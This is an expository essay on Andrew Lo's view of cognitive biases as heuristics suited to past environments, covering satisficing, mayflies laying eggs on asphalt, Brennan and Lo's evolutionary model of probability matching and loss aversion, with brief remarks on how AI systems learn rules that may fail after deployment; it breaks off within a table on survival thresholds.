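# Cognitive biases as rules suited to past environments, and whether AI systems' learned shortcuts fail the same way

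## The claim that biases are rules suited to an earlier environment

A heuristic is a simple way of choosing that uses little information and little computation. Econlib's *Herbert Alexander Simon* gives the example of saving ten percent of one's income every month, which spares the saver from forecasting decades of wages and expenses. A bias is a systematic departure from what a standard theory of rational choice or belief prescribes, so the errors lean in one direction instead of scattering as careless errors would. Three biases come up often in writing about financial markets. Loss aversion means giving a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. Overconfidence means rating one's ability, rank or accuracy higher than the facts warrant. Herding means doing what others do instead of following one's own information.

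Andrew Lo, a financial economist at MIT, argues that cognitive biases are heuristics that worked in earlier environments and do harm when the environment changes. This is part of his adaptive markets hypothesis, which holds that market behaviour comes from fallible people who compete and adapt as conditions change, and that selection removes some of them. AI systems also learn rules under one set of conditions and apply them under another, which raises the question of whether their rules fail in the same way.

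### The dispute over efficient markets

Lo meant his hypothesis to settle an old dispute in economics. One side holds the efficient markets hypothesis, which says that the price of a share or bond already reflects the available information about it. If traders could tell from today's news that a share would rise tomorrow, they would buy it today and push the price up until no profit was left. Prices would then move only on news that nobody could foresee, so nobody should beat the market for long except by luck or by taking more risk. The record of professional investors gives this some support. *Darwin visits Wall Street*, a 2017 MIT News profile of Lo, points out that fund managers find it very hard to beat a market index over an extended period.

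Behavioural economists, on the other side, have documented errors that people repeatedly make in the same direction. If investors erred at random, one person's pessimism would offset another's optimism and the price could still be about right, but shared errors do not cancel out. Lo's account of a crash depends on this. In his account, investors keep a market stable most of the time by deciding independently, but when they all feel threatened at once, they tend to sell at once.

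Lo objected that the behavioural side had a list of errors, which is not a theory of behaviour. In *The Adaptive Markets Hypothesis*, Lo (2004) proposed a theory meant to cover both camps by applying competition, adaptation and natural selection to finance. Under this theory, biases such as loss aversion, overconfidence and overreaction are what one would expect of individuals who adapt to a changing environment with simple heuristics. The dispute continued, and two decades later the legal scholar Richard Epstein (2025) was still criticising both sides in *Nudges, preferences and competences*.

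### When a choice is good enough

Lo built on an idea from half a century earlier. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, Herbert Simon (1955) pointed out that the standard theory requires a person to put a value on every possible outcome, rank all the outcomes consistently and attach definite probabilities to them. He saw no evidence that people do this in any choice of some complexity.

One of Simon's examples is the sale of a house, in which the seller must accept or refuse each offer before seeing the next. A seller who knew the odds of every future offer could work out the best policy backwards from the last day, refusing any offer below the price they could expect by waiting. Suppose the seller has three days and receives one offer a day, equally likely to fall anywhere between $10,000 and $20,000. On the third day the seller takes whatever comes, which averages $15,000, so on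 the second day the seller should refuse anything below $15,000. That policy raises the expected price from the second day onward to $16,250, which becomes the lowest acceptable offer on the first day. Real sellers can't do this calculation because they don't know the odds. Simon's seller starts with a high acceptance price, adjusts it up or down as offers come in, and takes an offer that meets it. Simon used the term "satisficing" for settling on a satisfactory option instead of the best one.

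Satisficing doesn't explain what sets the level that counts as "good enough". If the seller sets it by weighing the cost of further search against its likely gain, the seller has to do the full calculation that satisficing was meant to avoid. Lo argues that nobody calculates the level. People try things, keep what works and drop what doesn't, and the market eliminates poor strategies along with the people who stick to them. Simon had already proposed part of this. In his model the level rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are scarce, and he remarked in a footnote that a way of choosing might be judged by its survival value. Lo's main addition is competition between people. His account matters for biases because, if past results set the level, a rule works well only to the extent that the present resembles the past.

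In *Reconciling Efficient Markets with Behavioral Finance* (2005), Lo argued that poor results are unsurprising when people use a heuristic outside the setting in which it evolved, and that "maladaptive" describes such behavior better than "irrational". He compared it to the flopping of a fish on dry land, which looks strange and gets the fish nowhere, although the same movements under water carry it away from predators.

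The fish analogy is a little too convenient, because the function of a fish's tail is obvious, whereas it takes an argument to show that loss aversion has one. Lo's financial examples need the same care. In his 2017 book, *Adaptive Markets*, he describes fund managers who beat the indexes for a while and then do badly for years, which he attributes to their failure to keep adapting. But chance would produce similar results, since among thousands of managers some will beat an index several years running by luck alone, and most of those will then do worse.

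In *Time-Shifted Rationality and the Law of Law's Leverage*, the law professor Owen Jones (2001) reached nearly the same view from biology a few years before Lo. Jones calls a trait "time-shifted rationality" if it was produced by evolution acting on brains, made adaptive behaviour more likely in the ancestral past, and leads to irrational or maladaptive behaviour now. On this view, a moth that flies into a lamp does not have a defective brain, any more than a Porsche is defective because it cannot climb over logs. Jones also points to the body's stress response, which shuts down digestion, growth and sex. This worked well when most severe stress came from predators and ended within minutes, but it works poorly during a long divorce.

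Jones sees a practical difference between treating errors as defects and treating them as products of design. Someone who treats them as defects can record that they cluster in one direction but cannot predict which direction. If an error comes from a rule with a history, we should be able to predict from that history where the error will appear and in which direction. Jones adds that explaining a behaviour does not justify it, and whether a rule's past success makes it any less irrational today is a separate question.

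### Five premises

Put loosely, the claim is hard to test, because almost any habit must have been useful to somebody at some time. It becomes testable when split into five premises:

1. Selection or learning produced the rule.
2. The rule did well because of some feature of the past environment.
3. That feature has changed.
4. The rule persists.
5. The rule now does worse than an available alternative.

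A rule's past environment is the conditions under which it arose. A shift is a change in the environment that alters a feature the rule relied on. A rule misfires when a shift makes it do worse than an available alternative.

Any of the premises can fail while the others hold. A bias might be a side effect of the way brains store quantities, in which case it was never selected for. A rule might have done badly all along. Or it might do as well today as it ever did, and look bad only when compared with a calculation that nobody could carry out. The word "available" in premise 5 excludes that comparison. Premises 2 and 3 have to concern the same feature, because nearly everything has changed since the Stone Age and pointing to change in general proves little. Premise 4 is the easiest to forget, but it is needed because people learn, and a rule that costs its users money every week ought to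 fade unless something keeps it going.

### Mayflies on asphalt

Mayflies that lay their eggs on dry roads are a case that meets all five. Adult mayflies live only briefly, and the females must lay their eggs in water. Kriska, Horváth and Andrikovics (1998), in *Why Do Mayflies Lay Their Eggs en Masse on Dry Asphalt Roads?*, studied six species at a mountain creek near Budapest, where females were laying on a dry road one to five metres from the water. A single female's packet holds 6,000 to 9,000 eggs, all of which die on asphalt.

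The explanation lies in reflected light. Light reflected off a flat water surface vibrates mostly horizontally (physicists call it horizontally polarized), and many water insects use this to recognize water. To find out whether mayflies do too, the researchers laid sheets of different materials on the road and counted how many insects landed on a ten-centimetre square of each in 30 seconds. At the peak of one evening in May 1996, the count was 166 on shiny black plastic and zero on both shiny white plastic and aluminium foil. Darkness could not be the reason, because a matt black cloth of similar brightness attracted almost no mayflies, and warmth could not be either, because the sheets did not differ in temperature. When the researchers held the black plastic upright, so that its reflections were no longer horizontally polarized, the mayflies did not swarm at it.

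Measurements of the reflected light supported this. Its degree of polarization was 55 percent for the black plastic and 31 percent for dry asphalt, compared with 9 percent for the matt black cloth and 3 percent for the foil. Ripples and shade made the polarization of light from the creek patchier than that from the road. A smooth, dark road can therefore look more like water to a mayfly than the creek does. The open sky above the road and its warmth, which prolonged swarming by about 15 minutes, also attract mayflies, but those alone would not explain why females lay eggs there.

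All five premises hold for mayflies. Adult mayflies have little time to learn where water is, and other water insects follow the same rule, so it probably comes from natural selection. The rule worked because strongly polarized light coming up from the ground meant water, except at occasional tar pits. Water still polarizes light, but roads and plastic sheeting now do too. Mayflies continue to follow the rule even when a creek is a few metres away.

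Ecologists call this an ecological trap. In *A Framework for Understanding Ecological Traps and an Evaluation of Existing Evidence*, Robertson and Hutto (2006) set three criteria for one. The animals must prefer one habitat to another, or at least like both equally. Some reasonable measure of survival or reproduction must differ between the habitats. And the animals must do worse in the preferred or equally liked habitat than in another available to them. Robertson and Hutto also distinguish three ways a trap can form, which makes premise 3 more precise. The cue may grow stronger while the habitat stays the same, as on asphalt. The habitat may get worse while the cue stays the same, as when foresters spray insecticide on a wood whose fresh green leaves still attract insect-eating birds. Or both may happen together.

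Robertson and Hutto collected 45 papers that claimed to show an ecological trap or had been cited as showing one. Only eight contained a reasonable measure of preference, and only five met all three criteria, two of them without replication. The most common fault was to infer preference from crowding. Birds may crowd into a field because stronger rivals have driven them out of a better one. Most of these claims of mismatch fell short of proof even though biologists can run choice experiments and count dead eggs, so claims about the human past deserve at least as much suspicion. The three criteria also mainly test whether animals now follow a cue and suffer for it. Showing that the cue used to be useful requires separate evidence. The physics of water provides that evidence for mayflies, but it is much harder to find for a human bias.

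Szaz, Horvath and colleagues later described a bridge over the Danube whose lamps draw swarms of mayflies away from the river to lay their eggs on its asphalt. Robertson and Chalfoun (2016), in *Evolutionary traps as keys to understanding behavioral maladaptation*, judged that such traps were becoming more common. Sandoval-Granillo, Ensaldo-Cárdenas and colleagues (2026), in *Attraction to water and polarization in dragonflies and damselflies*, set out strongly and weakly polarizing trays, with and without water, at four localities in Mexico, ranging from a reserve with no cars to a town with 257. Most of the species present were not attracted to the trays, which shows that the same novelty need not mislead every related species. The team had expected insects in built-up places to be warier of artificial surfaces, as they would be if selection had begun to correct the rule, but found few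 significant differences. Of the insects they observed, 130 were males and six were females, so the study provides little evidence about where eggs end up.

### How a rule gets fitted to its environment

"Selection or learning" in premise 1 covers several processes that run at very different speeds. Genetic selection is the slowest. Jones cites a calculation that a heritable trait with a one percent reproductive advantage takes about 265 generations to spread from one percent of a population to 99 percent, or about 6,600 years for humans at 25 years per generation. A genetic rule can therefore persist long after it stops being useful. Culture and market competition work faster, because traders copy whoever has been making money and funds that lose too much close. Individual learning is the fastest, since a person may drop a habit after one bad loss.

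Lo's hypothesis draws on all of these, which gives it reach but makes it slippery. Someone who traces loss aversion to the genes can easily explain why it persists, but has to produce evidence about a distant past that left few records. Someone who traces it to a trader's own experience has the better records and the harder time explaining why the trader has not unlearned it. (Lo and Thomas Brennan later built a mathematical model of the selection part.)

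AI systems acquire their rules by yet another process, called training. Such a system is a computer program containing many adjustable numbers, often billions. During training, an algorithm gradually changes these numbers so that the system's outputs score better against a set of data or rewards. In reinforcement learning, one form of training, the system takes actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first trains on a huge body of text by predicting the next word or word fragment. Developers then usually train it further, often by reinforcement learning, to answer questions and carry out tasks. Deployment is the stage after training, when people use a system, often on inputs unlike those it trained on.

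## How natural selection can favour choices that look irrational

Genetic selection is the slowest way of fitting a rule to an environment, but it is the easiest to put into equations because a rule's success is measured by how many descendants its users leave. In *The Origin of Behavior*, Brennan and Lo (2011) present a very simple model in which selection can favour a way of choosing that gives each individual fewer offspring on average than another would.

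### The binary choice model

Each individual lives for one period, chooses once between two actions, *a* and *b*, has some number of offspring and dies. It chooses *a* with probability *f* and *b* with probability 1 − *f*. An individual with *f* = 1 always chooses *a*, and one with *f* = 0.6 has a 60% chance of choosing it. Offspring inherit their parent's *f* exactly, so the population consists of types, one for each value of *f*.

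In any generation, everyone who chose option a has xa offspring and everyone who chose option b has xb, and both numbers vary from one generation to the next. Because a bad generation for a is bad for everyone who chose it, the risk is systematic, meaning that it affects everyone in a population at once.

Suppose a type has N members, and N is large. About fN of them choose a and have xa offspring each, while the other (1 − f)N have xb each. The next generation then has about N × (f·xa + (1 − f)·xb) members. The generation after that multiplies the total by another such factor, with new values of xa and xb, and so on. Taking logarithms turns this long product into a sum. Over many generations, the average of the logged factors settles on its expected value, which is the type's long-run growth rate:

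μ(f) = E[log(f·xa + (1 − f)·xb)]

Here E means the average over the possible states of the environment, weighted by their probabilities, and log is the natural logarithm. Selection maximizes μ(f) only in the sense that the type with the highest value outgrows the others. If one type's rate exceeds another's by 0.1, the ratio of its population to its rival's grows by about 10.5 percent every generation, and about 22,000-fold over 100 generations.

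The logarithm matters because populations grow by multiplying. If every individual has 2 offspring in one generation and 4 in the next, the population multiplies by 8, whereas with 3 offspring in both generations it multiplies by 9, although the average is the same. A single generation with no offspring reduces the population to zero, however much it grew before.

### Why matching the odds wins

In Brennan and Lo's main example, action a yields 3 offspring in 60 percent of generations and none in the other 40 percent. Action b does the reverse, so one of the two always succeeds. The growth rate becomes

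μ(f) = log 3 + 0.6 log f + 0.4 log(1 − f)

Its slope, 0.6/f − 0.4/(1 − f), is zero at the maximum, f = 0.6. The winning type chooses a with probability 0.6, which is also the probability that a succeeds, and multiplies by about 1.53 per generation in the long run. The type that always chooses a will die out the first time a fails.

Always choosing a still gives an individual more offspring on average, 1.8 (0.6 × 3) compared with 1.56 for an individual with f = 0.6. The always-a type also has the larger average size after 20 generations, but that average comes entirely from the roughly 1 in 27,000 chance that a succeeds 20 times in a row. In that case a single ancestor has about 3.5 billion descendants, and otherwise it has none.

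Brennan and Lo (2012), in *An Evolutionary Model of Bounded Rationality and Intelligence*, simulated a similar case. Animals nest either in a valley, where offspring survive only in sunny generations (75 percent of them), or on a plateau, where they survive only in rainy ones. Five types started with ten members each, and each type chose the valley with a different probability, f. Judging by the numbers, each type also got its own run of weather. The type that always chose the valley had 13 sunny generations in a row and grew to almost 16 million, about 500 times as many as the f = 0.75 type had at that point. Then it rained and none survived. By generation 25 the f = 0.75 type had 174 million members, compared with 7 million for f = 0.9 and 61,000 for f = 0.5. The f = 0.2 type had died out.

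Psychologists call this pattern probability matching, which means choosing each option as often as it pays off. People do it in experiments where they repeatedly guess which of two outcomes will come next. If one outcome comes up 70 percent of the time at random, someone who always guesses it, a strategy called maximizing, will be right 70 percent of the time. Someone who guesses it on 70 percent of trials will be right only 58 percent of the time (0.7² + 0.3²).

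Exact matching depends on an extreme feature of the example, which is that a wrong choice leaves no offspring at all. Suppose instead that the right action brings two offspring and the wrong one brings one. With a succeeding 60 percent of the time, the best f rises to 0.8, and once a succeeds in at least two-thirds of generations, always choosing a is best. The model therefore predicts mixed behaviour only where each action sometimes does much better than the other. (Brennan and Lo also derive attitudes to gains and losses from the model, by adding a link between wealth and offspring.)

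Cooper and Kaplan proposed a similar coin-flipping strategy in 1982 and saw it as a form of altruism, since the individual gives up expected offspring and the population survives. Grafen disputed this in 1999 and proposed a measure of fitness based on the growth rate of survivors. Either way, matching can spread without any individual caring about the group, because families that mix their choices last longer than families that don't.

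### When each individual has its own luck

The result changes if the risk is idiosyncratic, meaning that each individual's outcome is independent of the others'. Action a still succeeds with probability 0.6, but in a large population about 60 percent of those who choose it succeed in every generation, so the population no longer has good and bad years. Its growth factor is the average number of offspring per individual, 1.8f + 1.2(1 − f), which is highest at f = 1.

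| f | Growth factor per generation, systematic risk | Growth factor per generation, idiosyncratic risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 0.6 | 1.53 | 1.56 |
| 0.8 | 1.38 | 1.68 |
| 0.9 | 1.12 | 1.74 |
| 1 | dies out | 1.80 |

Under idiosyncratic risk, acting alike is no longer dangerous. If 50 individuals all choose a, the chance that all of them fail in the same generation is 0.4 to the power of 50, or about 1 in 80 billion billion. Under systematic risk, the chance is 40 percent however many individuals there are, because they succeed or fail together. Identical copies of an AI model might do the same if they all met the same unfamiliar input. Brennan and Lo calculate that the best type under idiosyncratic risk grows 17.6 percent faster per generation than the best type under systematic risk, which makes it about 3,325 times as large after 50 generations.

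The same choice, with the same odds and payoffs, can be the best or the worst one for a lineage, depending on whether chance affects all its members alike or each one independently. An observer who watched one individual for one generation could not tell which case applied.

### What a shift costs

The growth formula also gives the cost of a shift. To take an example that is not in the paper, let each success bring 2 offspring, with the risk systematic again. A population with f = 0.6 has adapted to an environment in which a succeeds 60 percent of the time. Its growth rate is

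log 2 + 0.6 log 0.6 + 0.4 log 0.4 ≈ +0.02

or about 2 percent per generation. Then the climate changes and a succeeds only 30 percent of the time. With the inherited rule, the rate falls to

log 2 + 0.3 log 0.6 + 0.7 log 0.4 ≈ −0.10

so the population shrinks by about 10 percent per generation and halves in about seven. A population with f = 0.3 in the same environment would grow at about +0.08. The inherited rule therefore misfires, and the size of the misfire is the gap between the two rates, about 0.18.

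This gap is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure in information theory of how badly one set of probabilities fits events that follow another. When a succeeds, the f = 0.3 type has half as many offspring per member as the f = 0.6 type (0.3/0.6). When b succeeds, it has 1.75 times as many (0.7/0.4). The gap is the average of the logarithms of these ratios, weighted by how often each event now happens, which is 0.3 log 0.5 + 0.7 log 1.75 ≈ 0.18. It is zero if the inherited rule matches the new odds, and positive otherwise.

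The divergence becomes very large when a rule almost excludes something that then becomes common. A population with f = 0.9 grows by about 44 percent per generation in an environment where a succeeds 90 percent of the time. If the odds of a fall to 30 percent, it loses about 61 percent of its members per generation, while a population with f = 0.6 loses only 10 percent. Each rule was the best possible one for its own past environment, but the more lopsided rule, which gained more from the old odds, does much worse under the new ones.

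Selection can repair the damage if the right type still exists. Suppose one individual in a thousand has f = 0.3 when the odds fall from 60 to 30 percent. That type gains about 20 percent per generation on the f = 0.6 majority and catches up after about 38 generations, by which time the old majority has shrunk to about 2 percent of its former size. For humans, this would take more than 900 years at 25 years per generation. If the old environment had already eliminated the f = 0.3 type, the population could not recover in this model, because no new types can arise. Brennan and Lo acknowledge this in a note and take it to show the value of mutation and sexual reproduction.

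The environment can also change so that individuals no longer share the same risk, even though the odds stay the same. If *a* still succeeds 60 percent of the time and each success brings 3 offspring, but each individual's luck is now independent, matchers have 13 percent fewer offspring than those who always choose *a*. Lo, Marlowe and Zhang (2021), in *To maximize or randomize?*, propose that this happens in guessing experiments, where participants apply a rule formed under systematic risk to a game in which one person's result doesn't affect another's.

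### Inheritance, learning and shared risk

The model supports the first two of the five premises, since it shows how selection could produce matching and which feature of the environment would favour it. It does not support the fourth, that the rule persists after a shift, because it assumes persistence by making inheritance exact. With mutation, new values of f would keep appearing and a population would recover sooner. Some mutants would always choose a, and their descendants would presumably do well for a few generations and then crash.

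The assumption that nobody learns is more serious. Brennan and Lo's 2012 paper relaxes it by letting choices correlate with outcomes, so that an individual tends to choose a when a is about to succeed. They call this correlation "intelligence". It raises a type's growth rate, and if it has no drawbacks, the type with perfect correlation takes over. In the 60/40 example, an individual of that type would choose a in exactly the 60 percent of cases where a succeeds and have 3 offspring every time. Someone who only counted its choices would call it a matcher, although it never makes a mistake. Even when outcomes are independent across individuals, the best f for this type equals the probability that a turns out better than b.

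Intelligence requires attention, memory and planning. If these demands are too high, selection favours always choosing the same action. If they are moderate, selection favours limited intelligence combined with matching. This gives Simon's "good enough" a precise meaning, since a level of intelligence is good enough when any more would reduce the number of offspring. The extension also suggests another explanation for matching in people. They may be trying to predict the next outcome, which usually helps but cannot work when outcomes are random.

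The third assumption, shared risk, can be relaxed by degrees. Brennan and Lo's general formula for mixed risk treats individual luck as a constant added to the offspring from both actions. If individual luck adds an average of 3 offspring to each action in the 60/40 example, the best f rises from 0.6 to 0.8. If it adds 6, always choosing a is best, even though shared risk still determines which action produces 3 more offspring than the other. Matching thus requires that shared disasters account for most of the variation in offspring. Droughts and epidemics could have caused most of that variation in small bands of early humans, but injuries, quarrels and bad luck in hunting affect individuals, and Brennan and Lo don't estimate how the shared and individual risks compared.

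### Matching as a by-product

A rival account holds that selection never favoured matching. In *Do we expect natural selection to produce rational behaviour?*, Houston, McNamara and Steer (2007) point out that several rules may perform well where they evolved but very differently in a new environment, such as a laboratory. Selection could not have favoured one of these rules over another on the basis of how they perform there. If an animal has one that does badly in the laboratory, its bad choices there are a side effect.

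In *The evolution of decision rules in complex environments*, Fawcett, Fallenstein and colleagues (2014) develop the same idea. They stress that natural conditions are autocorrelated, meaning that they resemble conditions nearby and in the recent past. A bush with ripe berries today will probably have some tomorrow. Animals that expect such regularities will appear to make mistakes in experiments that remove them. For instance, honeybees trained on a 50 percent sugar solution are more likely to abandon a 20 percent solution than bees that have only known the weaker one. Leaving makes sense if better conditions in the past are a sign that better conditions may return. In *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour*, McNamara, Trimmer and Houston explain inconsistent preferences in a similar way. An animal's choice between two foods can change when a third appears, and in nature the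 third food's presence may be a clue to what will be available later.

Others have extended this kind of reasoning to probability matching, which Fawcett and colleagues do not discuss. Random sequences with independent outcomes are rare outside casinos and laboratories, so looking for a pattern usually helps. Gaissmaier and Schooler (2008), in *The smart potential behind probability matching*, argue that people who match are looking for one. A person who keeps trying patterns will end up guessing each outcome about as often as it occurs. Feher da Silva and Baldo (2012), in *A Simple Artificial Life Model Explains Irrational Behavior in Human Decision-Making*, evolved simulated animals whose fitness depended on predicting the next element in a repeating string. Their work shows how selection for prediction under limited neural capacity can lead either to matching or to sticking with the better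 option. The simulation contains no shared disasters, which are essential to Brennan and Lo's explanation.

Both accounts can satisfy the five premises, but in different ways. For Brennan and Lo, the rule is matching itself, and the feature that has changed is shared risk. On the by-product account, the rule is to search for patterns, and the missing feature is the patterns. If people match because they search for patterns, they should match less when the search is difficult or obviously pointless. If matching is an ancient rule for surviving shared disasters, it should be widespread among animals and should depend on how bad a wrong choice is.

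### What the experiments support

Saldana, Claidière and colleagues (2022) tested the first prediction in *Probability matching is not the default decision making strategy* by giving people and Guinea baboons very similar guessing tasks. In each task, one shape earned a reward 70 percent of the time. With two shapes, people matched or chose the better shape somewhat more often than matching would predict. With three shapes, which makes a pattern harder to look for, they maximized more. The baboons maximized in both versions. Earlier studies that Saldana and colleagues review found that people also maximize more when they know the sequence is random. These studies also found that people who match in random sequences do better than others when there is a pattern to find.

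Saldana and colleagues object that Brennan and Lo's explanation needs a choice that serves an individual poorly but could greatly benefit the population, and that guessing games offer no such choice. This objection is weak, because a misfiring rule is by definition one that people use where its conditions no longer hold. Their stronger objection is that an ancient rule shared by humans, ants and fish ought to appear in baboons and young children as well, yet both tend to maximize.

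The evidence from other species is also less clear than Brennan and Lo suggest, because they equate probability matching with Herrnstein's matching law. That law, first observed in pigeons, describes animals that divide their choices in proportion to the rewards they have collected from each option. *When Does Reward Maximization Lead to Matching Law?* explains that an animal that always chooses the better option in a simple guessing task obeys the matching law but does not match probabilities, so evidence that a species obeys the law is not evidence that it matches probabilities.

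Searching for patterns can't fully explain probability matching either. Koehler and James (2009), in *Probability matching in choice under uncertainty*, found that people kept matching when money was at stake and there were no usable patterns. Many of the matchers rated maximizing as the better strategy after reading a description of it. Koehler and James suggest that people quickly form an expectation, such as three green lights in the next four, and then use it as their plan for guessing. This account also treats matching as a by-product, since forming such expectations is useful in general.

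Lo, Marlowe and Zhang tested the prediction about wrong choices. They had 82 volunteers guess 200 times whether a picture of Angelina Jolie or Brad Pitt would appear next, and analysed the 75 who passed an attention check. One picture came up 70 percent of the time. Some participants earned two virtual dollars for a right guess and nothing for a wrong one. The model predicts that they will match, guessing each picture about as often as it appears. The others earned two dollars for a right guess and one for a wrong guess, and the model predicts that they will always guess the more common picture. The first group did mix their guesses more (p = 0.022 in a one-sided test). An ordinary account of incentives would predict the opposite, because a right guess was worth two dollars more than a wrong one in the first group and only one dollar more in the second.

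That does support the model, but the sample was small and the result has another possible explanation. The difference appeared only among participants who said they had followed a strategy. Of all participants, 44 percent claimed to have found a pattern in the random sequence, and these people mixed their guesses more. Participants who earned nothing for a wrong guess may have searched harder for a pattern. The experiment also differs from the model because it requires people to adjust f, which the model fixes at birth, to the payoffs of a computer game as though virtual dollars were offspring.

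### Whether people stop matching

People often stop probability matching. *A Re-Examination of Probability Matching and Rational Choice* (Shanks, Tunney and McCarthy, 2002) reports three experiments in which participants received large financial rewards, regular feedback and long training. Large proportions of participants came to choose the better option every time, and all three factors contributed.

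Newell, Koehler and colleagues (2012), in *Probability matching in risky choice*, separated some of the causes of matching by using a ten-sided die with seven sides of one colour and three of another. Participants knew this from the start, so seeing the rolls could not teach them anything about the odds. Among 100 students who made 300 guesses each, those who saw the outcomes chose the more common colour 87 percent of the time in the last 50 rolls, compared with 78 percent for those who did not. Describing both matching and maximizing (always choosing the more common colour) beforehand had a quicker effect, raising the figure for the first 50 rolls from 77 to 83 percent, but it made no significant difference by the end. Apparently, many people don't think of maximizing at first, and experience slowly leads them to it. They also had little incentive to find it quickly, because at two cents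 per correct guess, a perfect matcher could expect to earn only 72 cents less over the session than a maximizer.

These results fit poorly with a fixed, inherited rule and better with a first idea that people give up when they have enough practice and enough to gain. Brennan and Lo accept that animals with complex nervous systems can learn to avoid matching, citing Shanks and colleagues. But they conjecture that primitive rules become more prominent when the stakes are high enough to affect reproduction, whereas larger rewards made people match less in Shanks and colleagues' experiments. No laboratory payment matters as much as survival, so the conjecture could still be right about famines and wars.

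## Loss aversion

Brennan and Lo extend their model to loss aversion, which matters more to investors than probability matching does because it affects whether they hold shares at all. Economists measure loss aversion with a coefficient, λ (lambda), the weight a person gives to a loss divided by the weight they give to a gain of the same size, so λ = 1 means the two count equally. Someone with λ = 2 gives losses twice the weight of gains, and so will risk $100 on a coin toss only if winning pays more than $200.

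Suppose a coin toss pays $150 on heads and costs $100 on tails. On average, the bet earns $25. To a person with λ = 2, it is worth

0.5 × 150 − 2 × 0.5 × 100 = −25

so they turn it down. Someone who turned down 100 such bets would give up about $2,500 on average.

### Risk aversion, reflection and endowment

Standard economic theory explains caution by assuming that each extra dollar is worth slightly less to a person than the one before. This makes people averse to risk in general, but the effect is large when someone stakes their house and tiny when they stake $100. A person with $50,000 whose satisfaction rises with the logarithm of their wealth would value the coin toss above at $24.84, only 16 cents less than its average, so this kind of risk aversion can't explain why anyone would refuse it. Zeif and Yechiam (2022), in *Loss aversion (simply) does not materialize for smaller losses*,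 cite proofs by Hansson and Rabin that a person who refused small bets for this reason would have to be absurdly cautious about large ones.

The reflection effect is the tendency to avoid risk when choosing between gains and to take risks when choosing between losses. In a well-known example, a disease will kill 600 people, and most people prefer a programme that saves 200 of them for certain to one with a one-third chance of saving all 600. When the same choice is described as 400 people dying for certain or a two-thirds chance that all 600 will die, most people prefer the gamble. Collins (2019) points out in *The case against loss aversion* that writers often present this as loss aversion, even though the second version contains no gain to weigh against the losses. Brown, Imai and colleagues (2021) show formally in *Meta-Analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss-Aversion* that when both options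 involve only losses, the loss-aversion coefficient λ multiplies the value of each option equally and cancels out, so only a gamble that mixes gains with losses can reveal it.

The endowment effect is the tendency to value a thing more once one owns it. *Evolutionary Origins of the Endowment Effect* (Apicella, Azevedo and colleagues, 2014) describes an experiment by Jack Knetsch in which some participants received a coffee mug and others a chocolate bar. About 90 percent of each group declined to swap, whereas people who chose between the two split about evenly. Loss aversion would explain this, since giving up one's own item is a loss and getting the other is only a gain.

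Inertia might also explain the endowment effect. The consumer researchers David Gal and Derek Rucker gave people a pen or a chocolate bar, then made them actively choose whether to keep it or swap it for the other. Roughly the same share chose the pen whichever item they had started with. Collins finds this interesting but not decisive, because the new wording may have changed what people regarded as a loss. The endowment effect is therefore only indirect evidence about λ. This limits much of the evidence from other species and from hunter-gatherers, which concerns the endowment effect.

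### Wealth, offspring and the S-shaped curve

Brennan and Lo use "loss aversion" to mean the reflection effect, which is what their model explains. They illustrate it with two questions that MBA students at MIT answered over two decades. The first is a choice between a certain gain of $240,000 and a 25 percent chance of gaining $1 million, and the vast majority take the certain gain. The second is a choice between a certain loss of $750,000 and a 75 percent chance of losing $1 million, and nearly everyone takes the gamble. Together, the popular choices give a student a 25 percent chance of gaining $240,000 and a 75 percent chance of losing $760,000. The two unpopular choices have the same odds but are $10,000 better either way, with a gain of $250,000 or a loss of $750,000.

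To explain this, Brennan and Lo need a link between money and offspring. They make three assumptions about it:

- More wealth never means fewer offspring.
- Below a subsistence level, a person has no offspring at all.
- Limited resources put a ceiling on the number of offspring, however rich the person is.

A curve that starts flat at zero, rises and then levels off must be roughly S-shaped. It bends upwards near the floor, where each extra unit of wealth adds more offspring than the last, and downwards near the ceiling, where each extra unit adds fewer.

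Suppose that 1 unit of wealth supports no children, 2 units support one, 3 units support three, and 4 or more support four. Someone who can have 4 units for certain should not gamble on getting 3 or 5 with equal chances, which would lower the expected number of children from 4 to 3.5. Someone who can have only 2 units for certain does better to gamble on 1 or 3 with equal chances, which raises the expected number from 1 to 1.5. If each person's luck is independent, selection favours those who take this second gamble every time, but if everyone shares the same luck, the growth formula implies that the best type takes it only a quarter of the time.

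This derives the reflection effect but not a λ above 1. In the example, a person with 3 units would have two fewer children after losing a unit and one more after gaining a unit, which resembles λ = 2. A person with 2 units would have one fewer or two more, which resembles λ = 0.5. The same curve therefore makes losses matter more than gains for people who are comfortable, and less than gains for people close to the floor.

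Brennan and Lo's model also has trouble with framing. It assumes that the number of offspring depends on total wealth, so two descriptions of the same final outcome should lead to the same choice. Brennan and Lo see an advantage in the model's prediction that people with different amounts of wealth should respond differently to the same bet, which might explain why experiments disagree. But the model cannot explain the disease problem, in which changing only the wording reverses the choice.

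Brennan and Lo also report that the MBA students did not show the pattern when the sums were smaller. This fits their conjecture that inherited rules show up when the stakes are high enough to affect reproduction. However, the questions were all hypothetical, so even the million-dollar ones had no effect on reproduction. For the conjecture to explain the result, the students would have to be applying an inherited rule to large imaginary sums but not to small ones.

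### A threshold for survival

Foraging gives a more concrete version of the same idea. *On the Evolutionary Origin of Prospect Theory Preferences* (McDermott, Fowler and Smirnov, 2008) starts from biologists' finding that an animal close to starvation can do better by choosing an unreliable source of food. If the reliable source never provides enough, the animal can survive only by choosing the unreliable one, which sometimes does.

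In their model, a person must obtain at least τ units of food to live to the next period. The environment supplies a random amount with mean μ and standard deviation σ, so the chance of survival is

Φ((μ − τ)/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution, the curve that gives the probability of a result below a given level. This curve is S-shaped too. The person then chooses between a safe option, which adds *p* units of food for certain, and a risky one, which adds one unit with probability *p* and otherwise nothing. Both add the same amount on average.

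Suppose the supply follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of one meal, and *p* is one half. A forager who expects one meal more than they need has a 93.3 percent chance of surviving if they take the safe half-meal and a 90.9 percent chance if they gamble. A forager who expects to fall two meals short has a 6.7 percent chance if they take the half-meal and a 9.1 percent chance if they gamble. McDermott and colleagues conclude that selection would favour people who switch between caution and boldness as conditions change, especially where people often live close to the threshold.

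The same numbers show what the model implies about λ:

| Expected food | Chance of survival | Added by one more meal | Lost with one meal fewer | Loss divided by gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One meal too few | 16% | 34 points | 14 points | 0.4 |
| Exactly enough | 50% | 34 points | 34 points | 1 |
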